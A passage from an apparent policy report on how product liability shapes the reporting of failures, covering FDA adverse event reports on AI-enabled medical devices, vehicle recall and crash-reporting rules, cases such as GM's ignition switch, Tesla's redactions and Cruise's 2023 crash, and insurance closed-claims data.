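- Companies with less to fear from plaintiffs might report more freely.
- Fewer lawsuits would mean fewer stimulated reports.
- As with caps on damages, weaker liability might lead to more injuries, and so to more reports.

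*Riegel* also left room for claims that a manufacturer had broken federal rules. Some courts have since allowed patients to sue because a manufacturer failed to report adverse events to the FDA. Essure had premarket approval, so the allegation that Bayer hid complaints was one of the few claims plaintiffs could bring. The risk of such lawsuits gives makers of devices with premarket approval a reason to file that they might not have had before. A researcher who found more reports after 2008 could not attribute the increase simply to less fear of lawsuits.

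The late-reporting figures are weak evidence that liability makes companies more diligent. Among reports with valid dates, 22.4% of those on the highest-risk class of devices were late, compared with 6.9% for the lowest-risk class. Most premarket approvals are for devices in the highest-risk class, so the devices with the most protection from lawsuits also had the highest rate of late reports. But failures of these devices may take longer to investigate, and a few manufacturers with poor procedures could account for much of the gap.

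A better test would compare the share of reports filed late for devices with premarket approval and similar devices without it, before and after 2008. Unlike a count of injuries, this share doesn't depend on how many patients use each device.

*Mensing* would be harder to study because patients and pharmacists may report a generic drug under the brand's name. Lakhan also found that inconsistent drug names can split one active ingredient into several entries.

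### Reports on AI-enabled devices

The FDA clears most AI-enabled devices through its 510(k) route, which requires the maker to show that the device is similar to one already on the market. These makers do not have the protection of *Riegel*, so patients can generally still sue them under state law.

Babic and colleagues examined 823 AI devices that the FDA had cleared in this way and found 943 adverse event reports between 2010 and 2023. Two products, a system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of them. Their manufacturers may be more conscientious about reporting, or the products may have more users, so the high counts do not mean that the two are especially dangerous.

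Many of the reports contain too little information to explain the failure. All lacked the location of the event, 32% lacked its date and 30% lacked the reporter's occupation, compared with 90%, 22% and 13% of reports on devices in general. Location matters for AI because a model that works well in one hospital may perform badly on another's patients. Sometimes the manufacturer tried to find out more, but the user stopped replying.

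Even a complete report can be misleading. Both deaths in the sample involved users of the glucose monitor, and both reports indicated that the device was not responsible. In another case, a manufacturer reported an injury after its software for analysing blood flow to the heart failed to detect a patient's disease. The manufacturer then investigated and attributed the error to a human analyst, not the software. Babic and colleagues had expected that uncertainty over responsibility might cause companies to underreport, but this company reported an event for which its software was apparently not to blame.

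The manufacturer usually investigates the failure and writes the report, even though it may become the defendant if the patient sues. Several reports on the glucose monitor attributed the failure to misuse, such as using an expired test strip. These findings may well be correct, but outside readers can seldom check them, and the FDA does little to verify them.

The reporting form is also poorly suited to software that estimates probabilities. Suppose a tool gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease, and the patient turns out to be healthy. That is not clearly a malfunction, since the tool should be wrong about one such patient in five. If it gives 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, its estimates are too high, but no single patient's report would reveal it. A single report also would not reveal that a model has become less accurate as the patient population changed,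 or that it works less well for one ethnic group.

Babic and colleagues add that doctors who find a triage tool unhelpful may ignore it and so have no malfunction to report. The researchers propose that manufacturers send the FDA quarterly updates on significant changes to a model's training data or to the conditions in which hospitals use it, along with checks on its performance. This would shift some of the work of detecting failures from users to developers, who have the data to do it.

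Ren and colleagues searched for a larger group of 903 AI devices in MAUDE and in the safety notices that manufacturers had issued in 18 European countries. They found no match for 826 of the devices. Manufacturers had recalled 22 of those 826, just over half of the recalled devices in the study. Inconsistent product names may have prevented some matches, but an absence of reports is poor evidence that an AI device is safe.

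Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a Reuters investigation, examined the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. The FDA received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury in the roughly three years before the device's maker added AI. Afterward, it received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events, and at least ten people were reportedly injured by November 2025. Two patients who had strokes have sued, alleging that the AI contributed. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns the product, says there is no credible evidence of a causal link and that the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong.

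Reuters worked largely from reports that the FDA already had, so the injuries were not hidden, but the reports rarely pointed to the AI. Of at least 1,401 reports about AI-enabled devices from 2021 to October 2025, at least 115 mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. The rest could concern a broken cable or a software error that nobody recognised. Documents from the TruDi lawsuits might show whether software was at fault in some cases, but court orders have kept important ones confidential.

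### What a count of reports can show

The number of reports about a product depends on three quantities:

*R* = *N* × *h* × *r*

*R* is the number of reports, *N* the number of times people use the product, *h* the share of uses that go wrong and *r* the share of those failures that someone reports. Reports about TruDi rose from about three a year to about 25. Surgeons may have used it more often (*N*), it may have become more dangerous (*h*), or people may have become more willing to report problems (*r*), perhaps because of the lawsuits. The count alone doesn't show which of these happened.

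MAUDE, the US database of adverse event reports for medical devices, does not record how many times each device is used. *Adverse Event Landscape of Pulsed Field Ablation Catheters* (2026) had no figures for how many procedures doctors had performed with each heart catheter, so it warns against using MAUDE to compare the catheters' risks. *Federated Bayesian Surveillance of Mechanical Thrombectomy Adverse Events* (2026) analysed 8,617 reports on devices that remove blood clots, but could calculate only reports per year, not complications per operation.

 

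Some researchers have obtained the missing number from the manufacturer. *Real-World Medical Device Reports of SpaceOAR Hydrogel Spacer* used the company's yearly American sales, and the EndoAnchors study used a company estimate of about 7,000 systems. Dividing reports by sales gives *h* × *r*, which is still not the failure rate. A product with few reports per sale may be safe, or its users may rarely report failures.

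To find out whether liability changes reporting, a researcher must estimate the reporting rate *r* separately, which requires an independent count of failures. The HHS OIG had such a count for hospitals from its own reviews of patient harm. For AI devices, a researcher would have to identify failures by comparing a model's logged outputs with what later happened to the patients, then check which failures were reported.

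Individual reports can be useful without any of these numbers. Babic and colleagues found only two reports about a platform that lets clinicians monitor patients' heart rates remotely. In both cases, the platform had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people. Neither patient was seriously harmed, but another patient might be if the failure happened again.

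## Recall and crash data for products and vehicles

A company that reports a defect tells a regulator that its product may be dangerous, which is much of what a plaintiff has to prove. This concedes more than an adverse event report, in which a device maker tells the FDA only that a patient was hurt while using its product.

### The duty to report hazards and the limits on publishing them

For most household goods sold in the United States, this duty comes from section 15(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act. Manufacturers, distributors and retailers must "immediately inform" the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) once they have information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a defect could create a substantial hazard or that the product creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. CPSC's *Duty To Report Questions* sets the deadline at 24 hours but gives a company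 that is truly uncertain a reasonable time to investigate. Under a separate law, carmakers have five working days to report after they determine that a safety defect exists. Both deadlines depend on what the company has learned or concluded, so a company can delay its report by delaying the conclusion, though the regulator may later decide it should have known sooner.

Section 6(b) of the same act restricts what the CPSC can publish. Under the U.S. Code's *Public disclosure of information* section, the agency must normally give a company 15 days' notice before releasing information that identifies it, and must take reasonable steps to ensure the release is accurate and fair. The company can ask a court to stop the release. Stricter limits apply to hazard reports under section 15(b), which, with a few exceptions, the CPSC can publish only if it has filed a complaint about the product, accepted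 a written settlement, obtained the company's consent or found that public health and safety require it.

The law firm Mintz's *Consumer Product Safety Act, Section 6(b)* (2020) defends this arrangement, arguing that companies report more readily when they don't have to fear misleading publicity. Public Citizen's *CPSC Should Be Allowed to Name Deadly Products* says it gives companies an effective veto over safety warnings, and the Consumer Federation of America (2023) told the CPSC that releasing information often takes many years. In 2019 Consumer Reports linked the Fisher-Price Rock 'n Play, an inclined sleeper for babies, to at least 32 deaths, partly by using unredacted data the CPSC had sent it by mistake. Fisher-Price recalled the sleeper within days.

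Neither side compares the number of reports with and without section 6(b). Like California's public records exemption for AI incident reports, the section does not block discovery, so it probably eases fears about reputation more than fears about lawsuits.

Congress gave much stronger protection to another kind of report, which lawsuits trigger. If three lawsuits over deaths or grievous injuries from the same product model end in a settlement, even a confidential one, or a win for the plaintiff within a set two-year period, the manufacturer must tell the CPSC. Plaintiffs in other cases cannot obtain these reports through discovery, and the CPSC cannot publish them, so customers don't learn of the pattern reported to the regulator.

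### Early-warning data from carmakers

Congress passed the TREAD Act in 2000, after Firestone tyres had failed on Ford Explorers in crashes that killed more than 200 people. Ford and Firestone had kept information from the regulator, but liability can discourage sharing on the plaintiffs' side too. In 2001 *The New York Times* reported that some plaintiffs' lawyers and a safety consultant had noticed the pattern of tyre failures in 1996 but had not told the government, because they feared that an inconclusive investigation would damage their cases.

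Under the act, larger carmakers send the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, quarterly data on deaths, injuries, property damage claims, complaints, warranty claims and field reports. Much of this information exists only because someone wants compensation. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains that a carmaker has to report a fatal crash only if a third party has claimed or alleged a defect, so a crash may never enter the data if the family believes driver error alone caused it.

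Carmakers have also failed to report claims they received. In January 2015 Honda agreed to pay $70 million in penalties, partly because it had left 1,729 death and injury claims out of its early-warning reports over about 11 years. Honda blamed data entry errors, coding errors and an overly narrow reading of the rules. If that is right, Honda left the claims out by mistake, after people had already sued or complained.

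### Fear of lawsuits and the timing of recalls

A recall can prompt claims from people who had not connected their injuries to the product, and its date helps plaintiffs show how long the company waited. But waiting is also expensive, because each further injury adds to the damages, and a jury that sees evidence of a cover-up may award punitive damages. American courts generally don't let plaintiffs use a later safety improvement as proof that a product was defective, but they disagree about whether this rule covers recalls that a regulator required.

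Studies of recall timing give only indirect evidence of how companies weigh these costs. *Does It Pay to Recall Your Product Early?* (Eilert, Jayachandran and colleagues, 2017) examined car recalls that followed investigations and found that companies took longer to recall cars with more severe problems. Fear of large damages could explain this, but severe defects may also need longer investigations. Investors punished delay, which gives managers a reason to act quickly. The late device reports showed the opposite pattern, with manufacturers late less often in reporting deaths than injuries.

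Reputation also affects the timing of recalls. In *Hiding in the Herd* (2022), Mukherjee, Ball and colleagues studied nearly half a century of recalls by six large carmakers. Almost three-quarters of the recalls came in clusters after another company's recall, and the first company in a cluster lost up to 67% more in the stock market than those that followed. A carmaker could therefore have a reason to wait for a competitor's recall even if nobody could sue. Neither study separates lawsuits from the other costs of a recall, so they don't show that liability delays recalls in general.

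### The General Motors ignition switch

General Motors (GM) fitted the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other small cars with an ignition switch that turned too easily. A heavy key ring or a jolt could turn it out of the "run" position while the car was moving, which stalled the engine and disabled the airbags. GM engineers knew about the stalling by 2004, but the company did not begin its recall until February 2014. A compensation fund later accepted claims for 124 deaths.

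In a consent order with NHTSA in May 2014, GM admitted that it had failed to report the defect on time and paid $35 million, the largest penalty the law then allowed. The order also required GM to disavow training material that discouraged employees from writing plainly about safety. A 2008 presentation had listed nearly 70 words and phrases to avoid. Some were lurid, such as "death trap" and "rolling sarcophagus", but the list also included "defect", "problem", "serious" and "safety". Employees were to write "does not perform to design" instead of "defect".

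A rule against the words "safety" and "defect" makes reports harder to find and act on, because an engineer searching old reports for safety defects would miss those that followed the guidance. A rule against only lurid words might have made reports more accurate. The rule against "safety" and "defect" also fits the prediction that fear of legal discovery makes records vaguer without necessarily reducing their number.

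GM hired a former federal prosecutor, Anton Valukas, to lead an internal inquiry. Several employees told him that they took no notes at important safety meetings because they believed GM's lawyers did not want them to. That belief could have stopped them from taking notes even if no lawyer gave the instruction. Investigators who joined later had no written record of what earlier meetings had decided, and responsibility for the switch passed from one committee to another.

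GM was also settling lawsuits over crashes in which the airbags had failed to open. The terms were confidential, so other families could not learn from them. GM's outside lawyers warned in some of these cases that a jury might award punitive damages, but GM still did not promptly recall the cars.

The family of Brooke Melton, a nurse who died in her Cobalt in Georgia in 2010, brought the lawsuit that exposed the cause. Their engineering expert compared the switch from her car with a newer replacement and found that the newer one had a longer spring and plunger, which made it harder to turn. A GM engineer had approved the stronger design in 2006 without changing the part number. GM's parts records therefore showed the same switch in all the cars, and its investigators had been unable to explain why the airbag failures were concentrated in older ones. The family's lawyer showed the engineer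 the evidence at a deposition in April 2013. GM settled with the family for $5 million that September and began the recall five months later.

At GM, fear of liability made internal records worse, but a lawsuit later produced the most important piece of evidence. Several earlier lawsuits had ended in settlements before anyone found the part change, which was discovered only when a plaintiff paid an expert to take the switches apart.

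Valukas did not think fear of lawsuits was the main reason for the delay. Engineers had classified stalling as a customer convenience issue, and for years did not understand that turning the switch also disabled the airbags. He found no deliberate cover-up, but his law firm had worked for GM before. In 2015 GM admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had concealed the defect from regulators. NHTSA also missed the problem. In 2007 its staff proposed investigating airbag failures in Cobalts, but officials decided the data did not show a trend.

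### Crash reports for automated driving

Early-warning data arrive too slowly for software that can change overnight, and they don't identify cars that were driving themselves. In 2021 NHTSA issued a Standing General Order that requires named companies, currently 106, to report crashes involving two kinds of system. An automated driving system (ADS), such as the one in a robotaxi, does all the driving, sometimes only under certain conditions. Level 2 driver assistance, such as Tesla's Autopilot, steers the car and controls its speed, but a human must supervise it throughout and usually gets the blame for a crash.

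The table shows the rules since June 2025, when NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) took effect. They apply if the system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash to the end of the crash.

| | Automated driving systems | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Report within five days | Death, hospital transport, airbag deployment, a pedestrian or cyclist hit, or a vehicle towed away | The same, except for towing |
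| Report by the 15th of the next month | Other crashes with over $1,000 of damage; smaller ones if the car hit something or no other vehicle was involved | Nothing |
| How the company usually learns of a crash | From the vehicle | From the vehicle, if it has a data link; otherwise from the owner or a claim |
| Reports NHTSA expects per year | 5,425 | 3,704 |

The reporting period starts when the company receives notice of a crash from any source, including a news story, a customer complaint or a lawsuit. The company must report an allegation even if it has not verified the claim or disagrees with it. This largely prevents a company from delaying a report by refusing to reach a conclusion. A company that reports late or untruthfully risks a fine of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million.

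Under NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, a company must update its report if it receives new information but does not have to look for it. A carmaker that hears only that a crash happened can therefore comply while knowing very little about its cause. NHTSA estimates that each report takes two hours to prepare, including 20 minutes of a lawyer's time.

The 2025 amendment to NHTSA's crash-reporting order gave companies five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes. It also ended the requirement to report many minor crashes, and a Level 2 crash no longer has to be reported merely because a vehicle was towed. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA declined requests to add near misses and mileage, saying that near-miss reports would increase the burden on companies and that it could ask for mileage during an investigation. The order lasts until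 April 2028, and NHTSA plans to turn it into a permanent regulation.

### Why the crash counts are hard to compare

If liability encourages companies to report failures, robotaxi operators should report more crashes per mile than makers of driver-assistance systems, because robotaxi operators cannot easily blame a customer for a crash. This cannot be tested with the available counts, because companies do not have to tell NHTSA how many vehicles they operate or how far they drive. Wiacek (2026), in *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*, counted 1,493 crashes with an ADS engaged from July 2021 to June 2025. NHTSA now expects more than three times that number in a single year, even though it has narrowed its reporting rules. Much of the increase is probably due to the growth of robotaxi fleets. Insurance claims provide a separate count of robotaxi crashes.

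The order also applies a lower threshold to ADS crashes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, found that many of these reports describe events that a human driver would never report. In its letter to NHTSA, IIHS (2026) excluded 25% of the unique records it examined because the vehicle was off public roads, a human was driving or there had been no crash. It judged 78% of the rest less severe than the crashes people typically report to the police, which left about one in six of the unique records.

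Differences in data links distort comparisons between carmakers. Some cars report an airbag deployment to the manufacturer automatically, while owners of other cars have to tell the manufacturer themselves. A carmaker with good data links will therefore appear to have more crashes. Even a good link can fail. Senators Markey and Richard Blumenthal warned in a letter published by Markey's office (2026) that a severe crash can destroy a Tesla's communication equipment before the car sends anything.

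The senators also objected that Tesla's own safety statistics count a crash against its driving software only if the software was on in the five seconds before impact. If the software steers towards a barrier and the driver takes control eight seconds before hitting it, Tesla must report the crash to NHTSA but can leave it out of those statistics.

Tesla files about 85% of all Level 2 reports, which cover nearly 4,000 crashes, according to Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*. Tesla's cars probably drive more miles with driver assistance than any other company's and have good data links, so this share does not show that they are more dangerous. Tesla records a great deal even though its drivers usually get the blame, which complicates the prediction that developers log less when users bear the liability. Perhaps it does so to improve its software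 and to show in court what the driver did wrong.

### What Tesla redacts

Companies can ask NHTSA to keep three parts of a crash report confidential: the software version, whether the car was operating under the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative. Electrek found that Tesla had redacted 99.9% of the narratives in its Level 2 driver-assistance crash reports as confidential business information, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota had redacted almost none.

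Enough detail remains to identify some crashes. By October 2026, Electrek had matched nine of Tesla's reports to fatal crashes that the police and press had described without mentioning driver assistance. In Lake Mary, Florida, a lorry hit a Tesla stopped in a motorway lane, killing its driver. State troopers could not explain why the car had stopped. Tesla reported to NHTSA that driver assistance was on.

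That does not prove the software stopped the car. But a family that doesn't know the software was on has little reason to ask for its data or consult a product liability lawyer. Redaction can therefore prevent a lawsuit, whereas confidential settlements and sealed documents take effect only after someone has sued.

Tesla says disclosure would cause it financial harm. The harm could come from helping competitors, losing customers or attracting lawsuits, and the redactions alone don't show which matters most. Tesla also redacted its robotaxis' crash narratives until spring 2026, when it released all 17, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes*. Most of the crashes were not the software's fault. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that at least two happened while a remote operator was driving.

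Tesla has thus been more open about the cars it operates itself, where it has no customer to blame, than about the cars its customers drive. The 17 narratives about the cars it operates are mostly harmless, so releasing them carried little risk, and no other ADS operator redacted its reports completely. The thousands of Level 2 narratives could affect far more lawsuits. Tesla's choice may therefore still fit the idea that companies hide most where they are most exposed, even though it seems to contradict it.

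### Benavides v. Tesla

In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee admitted he had not been watching the road.

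In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned two-thirds of the blame to McGee and one-third to Tesla. It ordered Tesla to pay about $43 million for its share of the harm and $200 million in punitive damages. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict. Tesla appealed, and in July the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) and other business groups filed a brief asking the appeals court to set the verdict aside. The case was still pending in August.

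The plaintiffs needed the data the car recorded just before the crash, but Tesla told them it could not find any. They took a copy of the Autopilot computer's memory to a hacker known online as greentheonly, who recovers data from wrecked Teslas. FlowingData's *Hacker accesses crash data against Tesla in $243m ruling* quotes *The Washington Post*'s account of his search. He found the key data within minutes. The car had sent a record of the crash to Tesla's servers soon after impact and marked its own copy for deletion.

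Tesla said its failure to provide the data earlier was a mistake and not deliberate, according to Fortune (2025). It also argued that the plaintiffs' suggestion of a cover-up had misled the jury. But in October 2025 Judge Bloom sanctioned Tesla for violations that she called "willful" and "deliberate", Electrek reports.

The log existed from the start, so a law that only required Tesla to record the crash would have made no difference. An adverse inference might have helped, but a court can hardly penalise a company for withholding a log if nobody can show that the log exists. The plaintiffs could show it only because the wrecked computer had survived and they found someone who could read it. If the data had been only on Tesla's servers, they might never have learned of it. A hospital suing over a triage tool that runs on the developer's servers would face the same problem.

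Tesla had reportedly rejected a $60 million settlement offer. A settlement would probably have kept much of the trial evidence out of public view, as GM's settlements had.

### Cruise's account of its 2023 crash

On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a GM subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. Its software did not detect that she was under the car, so the robotaxi began to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

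Cruise had to describe the crash to NHTSA under the Standing General Order, but its first reports left out the dragging. The day after the crash, employees met California and federal regulators and tried to show them a video of the whole event. They didn't tell the regulators about the dragging, although more than 100 people at Cruise already knew. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, said that internet problems had interrupted the video in some meetings and that staff had wanted it to "speak for itself". The firm blamed poor leadership and a hostile attitude to regulators more than a plan to deceive them. Staff had also been preoccupied with correcting press reports that blamed the robotaxi for the first collision.

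The penalties came from several authorities:

- California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash.
- The state's utilities commission fined it $112,500.
- NHTSA fined it $1.5 million in September 2024 for the incomplete reports.
- In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

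The fines were small for Cruise, which spent more than a billion dollars a year, but losing the permits halted its California service. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Cruise separately settled with the injured woman.

This case is limited evidence of how liability affects reporting. Fear of the victim's lawsuit may have encouraged Cruise to say little, but worries about publicity and permits seem to have mattered more. The fines were for misleading regulators, so they gave other operators a reason to report fully whether or not a victim could sue. Cruise's cars had recorded everything regulators needed, but the company left some of it out of its report.

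### A recorder for who was driving

UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, requires certain automated cars to record whether the human or the system was driving. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane, mainly on motorways, while the driver looks away from the road. European countries and Japan apply the regulation, but the United States does not.

The recorder makes a short entry each time one of these events occurs:

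- The driver switches the system on, or someone or something switches it off.
- The system asks the driver to take over.
- The driver overrides it by steering, braking or accelerating.
- The system starts an emergency manoeuvre, or brings the car to a stop because the driver has not responded.
- The system detects a collision or a serious fault.

Each entry includes the date, the time to within a second, the software version and, for some events, the reason. The recorder must hold about 2,500 entries, which should cover six months of use. The entries must remain readable after a serious crash. National law determines who may see them.

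These entries can help determine who pays for an accident. Under a British law from 2018, for example, the insurer must compensate victims if an insured automated car causes an accident while driving itself, and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. Without a reliable record, the manufacturer has a reason to claim that the driver had taken over, and the driver has a reason to deny it. The regulation settles part of that dispute before anyone knows which side the data will support. It also requires the developer to keep the log, even if the log could give plaintiffs evidence.

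The recorder does not show what the car's sensors detected or why the software acted as it did. It may not settle who was to blame either. Suppose the system asks the driver to take over and the car crashes four seconds later. The regulation normally gives the driver at least ten seconds to respond, so the system was still driving, but a court might still ask why the driver did nothing. In Key Largo, Autopilot was on while McGee had his foot on the accelerator, and the jury blamed both him and Tesla. The regulation would not have covered his car, because Autopilot requires constant supervision.

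For an AI triage tool, the equivalent would be an entry each time a nurse accepted, changed or ignored a rating. The entry would show whether the nurse followed the tool, without requiring her to write anything a lawyer could quote.

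## Insurance claims as a source of failure data

Insurers usually try to find out what happened before they pay for a crash or an injury, so their files can describe failures that no regulator has heard of. Outsiders can learn from those files only if the insurer lets someone read them. American anaesthetists gained access to their insurers' files in the 1980s and used them to write safety standards. Cyber insurers have handled claims for more than two decades but have learned much less from them.

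### How a failure becomes a closed claim

In the triage case, the heart attack would become insurance data in five steps:

1. The woman demands compensation for an injury that the hospital's malpractice policy covers.
2. The hospital notifies its insurer.
3. The insurer opens a file, appoints a lawyer and collects the chart, statements from staff and expert opinions.
4. The insurer settles or fights the case and pays whatever it owes.
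5. It closes the file and records the cost and a cause.

If the recorded cause is "delayed diagnosis", a researcher looking for AI failures will probably miss the case.

Most failures never produce a full claim file. Suppose the tool rates 1,000 patients too low in a year. Nurses catch 900 of the errors, and 80 of the other 100 patients come to no harm. Of the 20 who are hurt, 18 never sue, some because they don't know that an AI rated them. The hospital settles one of the two remaining claims for less than its deductible, the amount it must pay before the insurer contributes, so the insurer never investigates. Only one of the 1,000 errors then leaves a full claim file, and even that one wouldn't if the hospital had no cover for the loss.

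That one file is also unlikely to be typical. Lawyers prefer cases with large damages, so claims overrepresent severe injuries. Some people with no apparent injury also file claims.

### The anaesthesia closed-claims project

In the early 1980s anaesthetists made up 3% of insured American physicians but accounted for 11% of the money paid for patient injuries, and their premiums soared. Little was known about the causes of serious anaesthetic injuries because they were too rare for even several hospitals to study from their own records. *The American Society of Anesthesiologists Closed Claims Project* (Cheney, 1999), written by the chair of the committee that ran the project, describes how the profession turned to insurers' files instead.

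A typical file contained the hospital and anaesthesia records, statements from the staff involved, expert reviews, summaries of sworn testimony and the amount paid. Much of this existed only because a patient had made a claim. The first insurers to take part were physician-owned companies and one large commercial insurer, St. Paul, according to APSF's *Closed Claims Study Seeks Data* (1986). The doctors who owned those companies stood to gain from fewer injuries both as insurers and as policyholders.

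Volunteer anaesthetists visited the insurers and filled in a standard form for each claim. If the project's staff questioned a reviewer's judgement about the cause or the quality of care, a second investigator reviewed the claim, and three investigators settled any remaining disagreement. The database did not identify patients, doctors, hospitals or insurers, and nobody could match an entry to its original file. By 1999 it held more than 4,000 claims from 35 insurers, and the participating companies covered about 14,500 of the country's 23,000 anaesthetists. OpenAnesthesia's *Closed claims* gives a later total of 8,954.

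The first 900 claims included fourteen cases of sudden cardiac arrest in young, healthy patients under spinal anaesthesia, a pattern that no single hospital could have seen. Staff had responded appropriately by the standards of the time, yet six patients died and the other eight had permanent brain damage. The researchers suspected that chest compressions pushed too little blood to the brain while the spinal block was relaxing the blood vessels, and they recommended giving adrenaline earlier. Later reports by other doctors supported this.

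Breathing problems were a much bigger category. Many patients had died or suffered brain damage because they received too little air, or because the breathing tube had gone into the oesophagus instead of the windpipe. The society's standards committee considered these findings when it decided to require two monitors, one for oxygen in the blood and one for carbon dioxide in the breath. Cheney says closed claims were the only substantial national evidence for the standards at the time, but doesn't claim that the project caused them to be adopted.

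It is much harder to show that the project saved lives. Deaths and brain damage fell from 56% of claims in the 1970s to 31% in the early 1990s, but that share can also fall because minor claims increase. If 56 of 100 claims are severe, adding 80 minor claims lowers the severe share to 31% even though the number of severe claims stays the same. Anaesthetists' premiums also fell, which suggests a real improvement.

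The best evidence that the monitors helped comes from comparing two kinds of injury in the claims. Injuries from inadequate ventilation, which the monitors should reveal, became less common, while injuries from difficult intubation, which the monitors should not prevent, stayed about as common as before. Even so, OpenAnesthesia reports that the fall in brain injuries did not correlate directly with use of the monitors. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* gives the project more credit, saying that anaesthetic deaths fell from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 and that the project was a major reason. Cheney thought that researchers could use closed claims to form hypotheses but not to test them.

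Part of the difficulty is that insurers compiled the files to resolve disputes. APSF's *Closed Claims Project Subject of ASA Panel* mentions that both the people involved in the event and later reviewers may distort the account. A doctor facing a lawsuit has reason to remember events favourably. A reviewer who knows that the patient died may judge the care more harshly than if the patient had survived.

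The files also don't show how many anaesthetics went well, so they can't be used to calculate how often failures occur. When claims revealed a problem with cardiac arrests in children but failed to explain many of them, the project helped set up a separate registry in 1994 that didn't depend on anybody suing. Sixty-three institutions reported nearly 300 arrests among more than a million anaesthetics, or 2.7 per 10,000.

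Claims are also slow. A claim usually closed about five years after the injury, so in 1999 Cheney was still waiting for enough cases to judge a 1993 guideline. Anaesthetists could wait because their methods changed slowly, but after five years a hospital would probably have replaced the version of the triage tool that failed.

### Why cyber insurers learned less

Cyber insurance covers losses from events such as data theft and ransomware, in which attackers lock a company's files and demand payment. State laws, starting with California's, required organisations to notify people of personal data breaches, but created no similar general duty for ransomware, espionage or attacks that knocked systems offline. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) explain in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that most organisations therefore kept such incidents quiet. The first cyber policies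 mostly covered data breaches because those were the only incidents with usable figures.

A company will almost certainly notice that ransomware has locked its files, so the missing records reflect a decision not to report. Schwarcz and Wolff say companies wanted to protect their reputations and avoid lawsuits and regulators, but don't estimate how much each motive mattered. Data breaches carried the same risks, yet companies reported them far more often, which suggests that a legal duty to report can overcome the fear of liability. The comparison is imperfect because customers whose data has been stolen may find out anyway.

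Insurers gradually built up claims data on other attacks, but these had two large gaps. To find out whether a safeguard such as multi-factor authentication works, an insurer needs to compare

(claims from firms with the safeguard ÷ all insured firms with it)

with the same fraction for firms without it. The top half requires knowing which safeguards each victim had in place. Claim files often omit this, partly because the lawyers who oversee investigations sometimes don't want it written down. The bottom half comes from questionnaires that policyholders fill in, which rarely capture how a firm has configured its defences. A firm may truthfully tick "yes" for multi-factor authentication and still have left it off for one old server.

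Insurers therefore set most premiums by revenue and industry, which gave firms little financial reason to improve their security. Past claims were also a poor guide to new attacks. Ransomware claims surged in 2019 and 2020, and insurers that had not expected the increase doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

The cost figures in claims are incomplete too. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that insurance covers only 28% of the losses in an average breach at an insured business, so a study of payments alone would miss most of the losses.

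Pooling claims data could have made it more useful, and American antitrust law allows insurers to do this. For years they mostly chose not to, because each hoped its own data would help it set better prices than its competitors. In 2021 several large insurers formed CyberAcuView, which analyses their combined data for its members. This helps insurers more than the engineers who could fix the weaknesses. In 2022 Congress passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents, and Schwarcz and Wolff expected the reporting to begin in 2026. They think it could have begun twenty years earlier if regulators had not relied on insurers to collect the data.

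### Waymo's liability claims

Robotaxis avoid several of these problems because their crashes are visible and frequent enough to count. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi operator, worked with the reinsurer Swiss Re to compare its liability claims with those against human drivers. Their first study covered 3.8 million miles. According to *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), Waymo's driverless cars had no injury claims. They had 0.78 property damage claims per million miles, compared with 3.26 for private cars insured in the same areas.

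According to the same paper, Swiss Re had to estimate how far the human drivers drove. But the gap in property damage claims would close only if they had driven more than four times the estimated distance. The small sample was a bigger weakness, since 0.78 claims per million miles comes to about three claims in total.

The second study, which Waymo (2024) announced that December, covered 25.3 million miles. Its human baseline came from over 500,000 claims and 200 billion miles of driving. Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall, and 86% and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars. The injury figure was still based on only two claims against Waymo, so one more would have cut the 92% reduction to about 88%.

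Waymo could take part in such a study because it operates the cars, receives the claims and knows the mileage. When a Tesla crashes with driver assistance on, the claim normally goes to the driver's own insurer, which may not know that the software was running and doesn't know how many miles its customers drive with it. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes that crash-rate comparisons also need mileage, so they can be made only for operators that publish their mileage.

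Even for Waymo, claims don't measure safety alone. People may be more willing to claim against a rich company than against an ordinary driver, or less willing when the company has video of the crash from every angle. The study cannot separate these effects from better driving.

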